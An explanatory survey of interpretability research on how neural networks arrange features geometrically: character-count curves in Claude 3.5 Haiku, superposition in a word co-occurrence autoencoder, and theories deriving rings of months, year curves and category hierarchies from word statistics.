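The toy model's loss would not favour this distribution, because it penalises a false reading for a neighbour as much as any other false reading. In line-break prediction, however, an error of one character usually makes no difference. Distant overlaps could still do harm, but the boundary heads' softmax suppresses the weaker scores that ringing produces, much as the ReLU suppresses small interference in the toy model.

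The forces in the simulation account for the ripples in Haiku's curve, but not for attention heads being able to slide the curve along itself. A boundary head needs a single matrix that moves every count along the curve by the same number of places. The wave construction allows this, because rotating each wave's plane by the right angle shifts all the points together. Gurnee and colleagues point out that curves like those in their simulation generally don't allow it. They also chose the forces by hand instead of deriving them from the task.

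### One behaviour and a naturally ordered quantity

The detailed account covers one behaviour in one model, and Gurnee and colleagues did not study how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, how it handles uncertainty in its count, or what it does when the next word has several tokens.

Haiku is not the only model with this curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for it in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma 2 9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks and Pythia 410M 63.8%, but the four GPT-2 models predicted only 12.3% to 19.7%. The largest GPT-2 has several times as many parameters as Pythia 410M, so the training data probably matter more than size. GPT-2 also had the least orderly curve.

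In the stronger models, three components explained at least 93.9% of the variance in the averages, while Haiku needed six to reach 95%. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, depending on the model. These results come from measuring activations without intervening on them. A curve in fewer dimensions should separate neighbouring counts less sharply, which would be consistent with Llama's large errors, but nobody has tested this explanation by comparing models.

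The restriction to ordered quantities is more serious. Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves for the row and column numbers of tables. Wurgaft and colleagues found open curves in Llama 3.1 8B for letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Distances along these curves had a correlation of 0.999 with distances between the model's output distributions, for both letters and ages. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. All of these quantities have an order that a researcher knows in advance.

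Gurnee and colleagues first studied the character count with probes and activation swaps alone and made little progress, partly because they had not yet separated the count from the line width. The dictionary features gave them the first clue, and they could fit the curve only after they knew which number to sort the activations by. Features such as "mentions a drug" and "is written in French" have no such number, and nothing in the simulation determines which of them should attract each other.

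## An autoencoder trained on real word co-occurrence

Prieto and colleagues trained the 2022 toy model on records of which words appear together in text, so that real correlations decide which features should attract each other. They call this setup Bag-of-Words Superposition. The network still computes $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, and only the data are new.

The text comes from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers left out very common words such as "the", kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest and treated each as a feature. They joined every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a chunk and set $x_i$ to 1 if word $i$ appears anywhere in the chunk and to 0 otherwise. This gave about 1.6 million chunks for training and 180,000 for validation. The network compresses the 10,000 values into $m$ numbers, for example 200 or 1,000, and then predicts from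 them which words were in the chunk.

Unlike the features in the 2022 toy models, words are either present or absent, with no strengths in between, and some are far more frequent than others. As in those models, the features are known in advance, and each word's direction is a column of $W$.

### Interference that helps

The reading for word $i$, before the ReLU, has a part that comes from the word itself and a part that comes from all the others:

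$$\underbrace{\|w_i\|^2\,x_i}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j}_{\text{interference}} \;+\; b_i.$$

When features are rare and independent, the interference does not depend on whether word $i$ is present. The network then has to keep $\|w_i\|^2$ close to 1 and use the ReLU and a negative bias to remove the interference, as in the 2022 experiments.

Interference between correlated words can instead help the network reconstruct them. Suppose "barometric" and "mbar" (millibar, a unit of air pressure) always appeared together, and the network gave both the same direction with a squared length of 0.5. In a chunk with both words, each reading gets 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. In a chunk with neither, both readings are 0. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

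The general case follows from a known result about the network without a ReLU. Its best solution makes $W^\top W$ the projection onto the top $m$ principal components of the data. If the data vary along at most $m$ directions, which means that their covariance matrix has a rank of at most $m$, the projection reproduces them exactly. With each value measured from its average, which the bias takes care of, the interference must then equal

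$$(1 - \|w_i\|^2)\,x_i.$$

So the other features supply exactly the share of the reading that the feature's own short vector leaves out, and add nothing when $x_i$ is at its average.

For example, twelve features evenly spaced around a circle might have values that always form a single wave, $x_i = \cos(\theta_i - \varphi)$, where only the position $\varphi$ of the peak changes between inputs. Two dimensions can store these values exactly if each feature's vector has a squared length of 1/6 and points at the angle $\theta_i$. Each feature then contributes one-sixth of its own reconstructed value, and the other eleven together contribute the rest.

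Real text is only approximately low-rank. The variation outside the top $m$ components causes errors. Some of these are positive readings for absent words, which a ReLU with a negative bias can remove. One network can therefore use both the low-rank structure and the ReLU's filtering, even for the same word.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition by the kind of readout needed to recover a feature. A feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others and a linear readout still recovers it well, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear readout does. Digons of rare features are in non-linear superposition.

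### Why weight decay favours sharing

Weight decay shrinks the weights, so it favours solutions in which the squared lengths of the feature directions have a small sum. If the network filters interference with the ReLU, each feature it stores needs a squared length of about 1, so storing all $d$ features gives a sum of about $d$. If it projects onto $m$ principal components, the sum is exactly $m$. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 for the ReLU solution and 200 for the projection.

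The comparison exaggerates the difference in practice, because a network with 200 dimensions would drop many of the 10,000 words if it relied on filtering. But filtering still requires about one unit of squared length for each word it keeps.

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary weight decay made their toy model drop most features instead of packing them together. This looks like the opposite effect, but in both cases weight decay pushes the network towards projecting the data onto its top $m$ principal components. Their features were independent, so the principal components were the features themselves, and the projection kept the $m$ features with the most variance and dropped the rest. In text, each component is a blend of many words, so the projection gives many words short, overlapping vectors, and the result looks like clusters.

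### A circle or digons from the same network

Prieto and colleagues first tested the theory on twelve synthetic features that imitate months. For each sample, they picked a point near one of the twelve positions on a circle and made each feature active with a probability that depended on its distance from that point. The probabilities below use the default settings in the paper's appendix and leave out a small random shift of the point.

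| Steps from the chosen position | Probability of being active |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 or 6 | below 0.2% |

About four of the twelve features are active in an average sample, and they are usually neighbours. This is much denser than text, in which a chunk contains only a small part of the vocabulary.

The researchers trained networks with and without a ReLU on the same data at different widths $m$. The linear network projected the features onto the top components at every width, which kept the circular pattern. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circle. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in digons instead. As $m$ approached twelve, the directions became perpendicular, and no trace of the circle remained in the weights.

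The switch at six dimensions fits the 2022 model, in which $m$ dimensions have room for at most $2m$ directions without positive overlap, so twelve features need at least six dimensions. With fewer dimensions, some features must overlap positively or be dropped, and overlaps between neighbours do the least harm because neighbours tend to be active together.

At six dimensions, digons become possible, and they work very well for these data because features on opposite sides of the circle are active together in only about 0.5% of samples, compared with about 13% for independent features with the same frequencies. With the settings above, six digons leave a squared error of about 0.06 per sample, compared with about 0.47 for the best linear solution. The digons have a total squared length of 12, compared with 6 for the linear solution, so strong weight decay should delay the switch to digons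 until the width is larger, although the paper reports the effect of weight decay only for text.

The same architecture trained on the same dataset produced either a circle or digons, depending on the network's width, so one cannot infer a special architecture from a circle in the weights or independent data from digons. Similar experiments with features correlated along a figure of eight or over a sphere gave the same pattern. The linear and ReLU networks gave similar results at two and three dimensions but diverged at larger widths, where the ReLU network's overlaps became sparse.

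### Results on Wikipedia text

Prieto and colleagues projected the learned directions for the 10,000 words onto a plane with UMAP and coloured the 4,000 most frequent words by category. A language model proposed the categories, and the researchers corrected them by hand. At $m = 200$, verbs, proper names, sports terms and other categories formed distinct clusters. Within the science cluster, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had its own area. The clusters weakened as the network got wider and had largely faded by $m = 800$, but adding weight decay at that width brought them back.

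Two other plotting methods also showed clusters, but all of this evidence is visual, and methods such as UMAP tend to exaggerate the separation between groups. The paper gives no score for how strongly words cluster at each width.

The months formed a circle in calendar order. In WikiText, January shares a chunk with February or December more often than with August, and PCA of the month values in the data alone gives a ring. PCA of the twelve learned directions in a network with $m = 1{,}000$ gave the same ring, with seasonal words next to the months they occur with. The months also ripple along a third component, as character counts do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Clusters appeared again with a second collection, OpenWebText, along with a ring of weekdays.

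A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and no two months were exactly perpendicular, so by the paper's definition the months are in linear superposition. This rules out digons of the 2022 kind. But the ring can't be the source of this accuracy, because its plane holds only two numbers per chunk, too few to tell which of the twelve months appear unless months appear in very rigid patterns. Most of the accuracy must come from directions that separate each month from the others but don't show up in a two-dimensional plot. The ring is a real pattern in the overlaps, but the months in this network may be closer to perpendicular than they look in the plot.

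Constructive interference is easier to see in rarer words. Prieto and colleagues compared how well the network reconstructs a word in real chunks and in an artificial input that contains only that word. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the $R^2$ was above 0.5 in real chunks but near zero for the word alone. Of the validation chunks containing "Beatles", 81% gave a better reconstruction than the word alone. Related words in the chunk increase the input to the ReLU for "Beatles", and the ReLU and negative bias usually keep the output at zero when those words appear without it.

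"Christmas" is frequent enough to have a longer vector, but on its own it produces an output of only 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" supply much of the rest. If a chunk mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. Context also improved the reconstruction of "Christmas" in 81% of cases, and that of "mbar" in every case. However, the network responds weakly when one of these words appears in an unusual context.

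A word's position among its relatives is therefore a poor guide to how well the network represents it. Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 and still found semantic clusters. The network had learned which words belong together before it could reliably tell which one was present. So finding a tidy cluster in a language model doesn't show that the model distinguishes the cluster's members well.

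At $m = 800$, with a threshold of 0.5 for successful recovery, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. Presumably, neither kind of decoder reached the threshold for most of the remaining 5,400 or so words. The threshold is lenient, because a linear readout of a feature in a digon already explains half of its variance. Still, the counts suggest that a wide network without weight decay relies mostly on the ReLU, as in the 2022 model.

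Frequency also determines how wide the network can get before a group loses its ordered shape. Prieto and colleagues measured the total overlap within two groups, the months and the first ten Roman numerals. In narrow networks, both groups were in order. As $m$ increased, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the rarer Roman numerals were still in order.

The results also depend on chunk size. With longer chunks, each sample contains more words, but fewer principal components explain 95% of the variance in the data, and a linear readout reproduces more of the ReLU network's output. The researchers chose the chunk size, so the balance between the two kinds of superposition partly reflects how they defined co-occurrence.

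### Circles and maps without correlated inputs

Some networks, most famously small ones trained on modular addition, form circles even when all pairs of inputs occur together equally often. To explain these circles, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as "this token is the word cat". A value-coding feature is a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a town's latitude. If a network stores latitude and longitude this way, plotting the towns along those two directions gives a map, even if the network learned nothing about which towns appear together in text.

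Their first task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network stored each number as a learned list of 100 values and passed the two lists through three layers of ReLU neurons. Circles help here because angles add. If the network places the number $a$ at the angle $\alpha = 2\pi k a/113$ for some whole number $k$, and $b$ at the corresponding angle $\beta$, then

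$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and the angle of the sum loses any full turn, just as the remainder loses any multiple of 113. Prieto and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the learned lists, as earlier work on modular addition had.

The order on such a circle comes from the task. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the training and validation data combined, so the inputs didn't indicate that 5 is close to 6. For most values of $k$, consecutive numbers aren't neighbours on the circle. With $k = 5$, for example, the neighbours of 0 are 45 and 68.

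The second task used the 1,000 most populated cities in the United States. Given two cities, such as Seattle and Denver, the network had to choose which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. The pairs were again unique. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and the plotted predictions put the cities in the right places on a map.

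To check that the networks use these values, the researchers split each learned list into a part inside the small subspace that holds the value-coding features and a part perpendicular to it, then removed one part or the other.

| Test | City directions: accuracy | City directions: loss | Modular addition: accuracy | Modular addition: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 97.9% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.0001 |
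| Only the value-coding subspace kept | 93.2% | 0.29 | 94.0% | 0.16 |
| Value-coding subspace removed | 22.4% | 6.39 | 3.1% | 11.75 |

Keeping only the value codes meant replacing more than 90% of the dimensions with their averages, so most of the accuracy depends on a small part of the space. Without the value codes, the addition network performed near chance (0.9%). Loss rose when only the value codes remained, so the other dimensions still contribute something, at least to the networks' confidence.

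The cities are in superposition if each one counts as a feature, because a thousand features then share two dimensions and overlap heavily. Prieto and colleagues instead treat latitude and longitude as the features, because this description matches what the network computes. There are then only two features, and they need not interfere.

Value codes also fit poorly with one version of the linear representation hypothesis. Doubling the vector for "this passage is in French" can represent a stronger presence of French, but doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which represents a different angle. Rings of presence-coding features avoid this problem, because in the word experiments they form from features that each have a single direction. Prieto and colleagues therefore argue that the ring of months in language models is not necessarily evidence against the hypothesis.

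They propose telling the two cases apart by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features are active together. The months pass this test in WikiText, but the test is inconclusive in a language model, because a ring used for calendar arithmetic would have the same order. Feucht and colleagues provide better evidence against a value code with a period of twelve by finding that Llama 3.1 8B adds months in base 10 even though it has the ring. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks more like a value code, because attention heads compute with positions on its curve. A single concept could also combine both kinds. In Prieto and colleagues' example, the vector for a city might have one component that identifies it and another that holds its coordinates.

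*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests a way to apply the test to features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The method looks for geometry in the features' activations, not their directions, so any structure it finds must come from which features are active together. The paper reports finding geometric structure this way, and its test cases include twelve month-related features in an SAE for Google's Gemini. If the directions and the activations gave the same ring, that would support the correlation-based account, but it wouldn't prove that the correlations caused the directions.

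### Differences from a language model

Prieto and colleagues show that realistic word correlations are enough to produce clusters and rings in a network that would otherwise form digons. They don't establish that clusters and rings in language models arise for the same reason, and they don't compare their predicted overlaps with those in any language model.

The autoencoder's input is a bag of words, which has no word order, no grammar and only one feature per word, while most of the features that researchers report in language models depend on context. The result does match one finding from real models, that SAE entries active in the same blocks of 256 tokens tend to have similar directions.

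The tied weights matter because the autoencoder writes and reads each word with the same vector, which leaves little freedom in how the vectors are arranged. Language models can read a feature with a different vector from the one they use to write it. In a linear autoencoder with separate weights, one can stretch all the writing vectors along some direction and undo the stretching when reading, without changing the output. A circle and a long ellipse can then have the same loss. Weight decay on both sets of weights would reduce this freedom, but Prieto and colleagues leave networks with separate weights to future work.

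The task Prieto and colleagues gave their autoencoder also differs from predicting the next token. Liu and colleagues similarly note that their own toy model returns its input, whereas a language model maps a whole document to one token, so its inputs and outputs belong to different spaces. To get closer to a language model, Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 16,000 words. At each position, it had to mark every word that had appeared so far. Clusters and a ring of months formed there too, with a weight decay of 0.05, much weaker than the 4 used in some of the autoencoder experiments. This suggests that attention layers don't prevent the effect. But like the autoencoder, the transformer had to report which words were in its input, and it used the same vectors for reading and writing.

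The most serious gap concerns the months. Constructive interference requires two features to be active at the same time. A chunk of 20 paragraphs can mention both December and January, so overlap between their vectors helps the autoencoder. But a single token in a language model cannot be both December and January, so any positive overlap between their features produces a false reading. In the 2022 experiments, mutually exclusive features ended up in opposite directions, yet researchers have found rings at the month's own token in which January lies next to December.

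There are two ways around this difficulty. First, the activation at a token also carries information about the preceding text, so features such as "the text has mentioned December" and "the text has mentioned January" can be active together. The transformer experiment concerns features of this kind, but it doesn't explain a ring that appears when the prompt names only one month. Second, training may draw the vectors for neighbouring months together because the months occur in similar contexts, whether or not they occur with each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* supports this for simple word vectors. The ring of months remains after all direct co-occurrences between months are removed, because the use of words such as "ski" also varies with the seasons.

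## Deriving circles and hierarchies from word statistics

Dhruva Karkada and colleagues derive the ring of months mathematically in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, whereas Prieto and colleagues trained a network and inspected its weights. The derivation assumes only that, after adjusting for how common each month is, how often two months appear near each other depends only on the gap between them. January and February should then appear together about as often as August and September.

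### From counts to vectors

The derivation applies to word embedding models such as word2vec, which are older and simpler than today's language models. They give each word a single vector, whatever its context, and learn only from which words appear within a short distance of each other. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear in the same short window of text. The theory uses the table

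$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they appear together three times as often as that. Every entry lies between −2 and 2.

Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately chooses vectors whose dot products match this table as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The best match comes from the table's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across words that multiplication by the table only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate, and a word's position on that coordinate is $\sqrt{\lambda}$ times its value in the eigenvector. A model with few dimensions keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The table's eigenvectors and eigenvalues therefore determine the geometry of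 the word vectors.

### Twelve months on a circle

If entries depend only on the gap $d$ between months, each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. Such a table is circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see why, give month $m$ the value $\cos(30°km)$, a wave that completes $k$ cycles in a year. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum over all the months. The months $d$ places ahead and $d$ places behind have the same weight, $C(d)$, and their values add up to

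$$\cos(30°k(m+d)) + \cos(30°k(m-d)) = 2\cos(30°kd)\,\cos(30°km).$$

This is the original value for month $m$, multiplied by a number that is the same for every month. The whole sum therefore returns the same wave, scaled by

$$\lambda_k = C(0) + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} C(d)\cos(30°kd) + C(6)\cos(180°k).$$

A sine wave and a cosine wave with the same number of cycles have the same eigenvalue, so most waves come in pairs, and each pair spans a plane.

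For example, with invented numbers, the entries could be 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for adjacent months, 0.3 for months two apart, 0.1 for months three apart, and 0 for the rest.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Dimensions | Position of the months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1 | All at the same point |
| 1 | 2.34 | 2 | A circle in calendar order |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2 | Twice around a circle, with January on top of July |
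| 3 | 0.40 | 2 | Three times around a circle |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2 | Four times around a circle |
| 5 | 0.26 | 2 | Five times around a circle |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1 | Two alternating points |

PCA subtracts the mean, which removes the constant pattern in the top row. The leading plane then contains the calendar circle and explains 52% of the remaining variance, and the next plane explains 24%. A three-dimensional plot adds one wave with two cycles a year to the circle, so the ring rises and falls twice and looks like a saddle.

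The constant pattern also explains why the ring lies away from the origin. If months appear together more often than chance at every gap, we can represent this by adding 1 to every entry of the example. The top eigenvalue then rises from 3 to 15 and all the others stay the same, so the ring keeps its shape but moves further from the origin.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested the assumption on text8, a 17-million-token Wikipedia extract, after separating the month May from the verb "may". The average entry for each gap predicted the individual entries with an $R^2$ of 0.87. In the resulting vectors, the median step between months was 31 degrees in the leading plane and 66 degrees in the next, compared with 30 and 60 under exact symmetry.

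This derivation does not single out the polytopes of the 2022 toy model. If words were independent and otherwise alike, all entries between different words would be 0 and all eigenvalues would be equal, so the model could keep any patterns. Digons would be one of infinitely many solutions, because this objective has no ReLU.

### Years, which do not wrap around

The circulant argument fails for years, since 1700 does not follow 2020. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the gap for both months and years, which let them solve the open-ended case as well. They place the years on a scale from −1 to 1 and let co-occurrence fall as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. With $\sigma = 1$, for example, their formulas give about 0.65 of a cycle for the leading component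 and 1.05 for the next. Plotting these two components against each other gives a horseshoe. Further components add faster, weaker waves, which appear as ripples along the curve.

These waves also make the year easy to read with a linear probe, because a weighted sum of sines and cosines can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks at least as fast as about $1/r$ when the probe uses $r$ components, or $1/\sqrt r$ for positions on a map. Co-occurrence is therefore enough for a probe to read dates or latitudes from a model, even if the model has no separate direction for them and doesn't use them.

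To test the predictions, they built word vectors from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars. The kinks appear because Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that their word statistics depend on more than the gap between two years.

The researchers then compared the theory with activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "In the year 1776". The months and years had the predicted overall shapes, but with deviations that word statistics don't account for. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory predicts patterns that vary slowly across the map. The researchers found these patterns in Gemma only after setting aside the strongest one, which picked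 out names with two tokens, such as New York.

The predicted geometry also matches the observed geometry only loosely. The derivation assumes the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive ones. As a result, the theory gets the relative sizes of the waves about right but usually not their absolute sizes. For the states, the researchers chose the two constants of the co-occurrence function by eye, and the comparison with Gemma consists mainly of plots that look alike.

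### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

A match between statistics and geometry could be a coincidence, so changing the statistics is a more informative test. Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and computed new word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors were close to the deleted values.

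The proposed explanation is that the time of year affects many words besides the months. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". If each word has a peak season, the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depends on the gap between their peaks, and the whole seasonal vocabulary shares the same slow waves. The eigenvalues of these waves grow with the number of seasonal words. The deletion changes only 144 of 625 million entries, too few to disturb them.

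This result depends on compression. In the idealised theory, a model with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros exactly. A model with fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns, which restore the months' arrangement.

Two further tests support the account. When the researchers kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the entries between months still at 0, the circle returned. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. The error also fell as they added more helper words, and fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

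In these experiments, Karkada and colleagues edited a table of counts. They did not train a language model on altered text to see whether its ring would change.

### The same argument for a tree

The theory of months leaves categories unexplained, as its limitations section acknowledges. One of its researchers, Matthieu Wyart, took up that case with Andres Nava in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They assume that the entry for two words depends only on the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree. "Bird" is one step from "animal", two from "fish" and four from "flower". In Wikipedia, the average entry fell roughly as

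$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d},$$

which is 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two and 0.01 at four. Individual pairs scatter around these averages, and the theory ignores the scatter.

Swapping two identical branches of the tree changes no distances, just as moving every month forward by one place leaves the gaps between months unchanged. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each one gives two such branches either the same values or values with opposite signs. Nava and Wyart prove that, for regular trees, the leading eigenvector that separates two large branches has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading eigenvector that separates two smaller branches. The table applies the fitted formula to a tree of seven words: organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish.

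| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words with the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| General words against specific ones | 1.73 |

So the principal components describe the tree from coarse to fine. The last two values are close together, however, so a little noise could mix the fine splits with the contrast between general and specific words. Nava and Wyart allow for this by comparing the space spanned by several leading eigenvectors instead of comparing the eigenvectors one by one.

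Nava and Wyart's extension to trees with more than two branches per node predicts the shape of the category simplex. Three subcategories at equal distances from one another have equal dot products, so their idealised vectors form an equilateral triangle, a more specific shape than the simplex of Park and colleagues. The experiments used binary trees, where the simplex is a line segment, so the equilateral triangle remains a prediction.

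The overlaps behind this geometry are small. The fitted formula gives "bird" and "fish" a cosine of only 0.085, about four times the chance level in 2,048 dimensions. Averaging over many animal words cancels most of what is particular to each word and keeps what they share, which may be why vectors for categories have a much clearer geometry than vectors for single words.

### How well the tree fits

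Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 WordNet words that have one clear sense and are a single token in Gemma 2B. They sampled 15-word binary trees from these, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words such as "organism" and "cognition". They compared the predicted leading eigenvectors with those of word2vec-style vectors and of Gemma's unembedding vectors, after whitening. Both matched the predictions much better than shuffled words did, and also better than a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors but changed their places in the tree. Seven-word trees allowed 144 roots, and the match was better than the stricter control for most of them.

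They also repeated the orthogonality test of Park and colleagues on vectors built only from the fitted formula, sampling 70% of the words separately for each category. As in Gemma, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's, but the values varied more than Gemma's, and the match was not exact even without noise. Shuffling the word vectors broke the pattern, so it does not come from the nested word lists.

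Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their experiments support the weaker claim that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce near-orthogonality. A language model might also keep "is an animal" separate from "is a bird" because it has to predict words from both, and a match with word statistics cannot rule that out.

### Distances in a concept and angles between vectors

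Both theories derive vectors from statistics. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, instead ask how distances within a concept relate to angles between its vectors, but they don't explain how training produces the relation. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. The distance between two years is $|x-y|$, and the distance between two dates is the shorter way around the calendar. A yes-or-no feature has a single value.

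They assume that each value of the concept corresponds to one vector of length 1, that the correspondence is continuous, and that the cosine between the vectors for two nearby values is about $1 - c\,\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the values and $c$ is a constant. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, here about $2c\,\delta^2$, so a small step $\delta$ in the concept becomes a step of about $\sqrt{2c}\,\delta$ in activation space. Because the factor $\sqrt{2c}$ is the same everywhere, adding up small steps gives a distance along the curve that is proportional to distance in the concept, however much the curve bends.

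Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. For dates, distances along the curve correlated at 0.97 with calendar distances. They call the match for colours only weakly plausible.

The years were in almost perfect order, but their spacing didn't fit $|x-y|$, because recent years lay further apart. A scale based on the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, raised the correlation to 0.99. On this scale, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the distance from 1900 to 1909. Since the researchers chose the scale after finding that $|x-y|$ didn't fit, its fit is weaker evidence than the fit for dates. The scale also conflicts with the assumption that only the gap between years matters. Modell and colleagues did not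 measure co-occurrence, so it is unclear whether recent years are also further apart in the text's word statistics.

The two accounts also disagree about very short distances. If co-occurrence falls exponentially and the vectors keep every wave, the cosine falls in proportion to $\delta$, not $\delta^2$, and the assumption of Modell and colleagues fails. It holds if the vectors keep only a few slow waves, because each wave is flat at its peak. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues had to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components before the distances matched. They suspect instead that the similarities a model represents are much richer than those in a simple calendar or colour wheel.

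### From word vectors to transformers

The proofs of both co-occurrence theories apply to models that give each word a fixed vector, and the theories' predictions are most accurate in the parts of a transformer that resemble such a model. For hierarchies, the predictions closely matched Gemma's unembedding vectors. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though still above the shuffled controls. The middle-layer test used single-word prompts and did not include a search for the best layer.

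Theories with one vector per word can't describe how context changes the geometry. When the prompt was only "May", the activation of "May" stayed off the ring of months through all of Gemma 2 2B's layers. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its place on the ring as it passed through the layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) addresses part of this gap. It reports that corpus averages are enough to describe much of how the average vector for each token type changes across layers.

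Storan and colleagues generalise the argument about months to other symmetries and apply it to the spherical arrangement of stars and constellations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found in language models. If the rate at which two objects are mentioned together depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere plus finer patterns, which are equivalent to higher-frequency waves. Five of seven language models had these patterns in the predicted order.

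In text8, however, the co-occurrence of these names had almost no correlation (0.01) with their positions in the sky. The researchers found the relation only in four star guides, which they selected from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrences matched the sky. Word vectors from these guides placed the objects roughly correctly, with an average cosine of 0.55 to their true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Selecting the books for this match builds in some of the result. Averages over a whole corpus can also miss a structure that a language model has, perhaps because a prompt about the sky brings out what the model learned from a small share of its training text.

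Storan and colleagues add that many families of words will have no such symmetry. The features of drugs, legal terms or programming errors form no obvious circle, line or regular tree, and the theories give no closed formula for them, although one can still compute eigenvectors from the counts.

The theories also do not describe points that no word occupies. They give vectors for Monday and Tuesday but do not address Gupta and colleagues' question of whether the arc between them means anything.

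The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a harder case. Karkada and colleagues list its rippled curve among the phenomena their theory explains, and slow waves describe its shape. But a count of 42 is not a word, so it has no entry in a table of word co-occurrences. One could extend the theory by treating counts as words, since neighbouring tokens have similar counts, but the proofs don't cover that case. Gurnee and colleagues' compression argument also explains the ripples.
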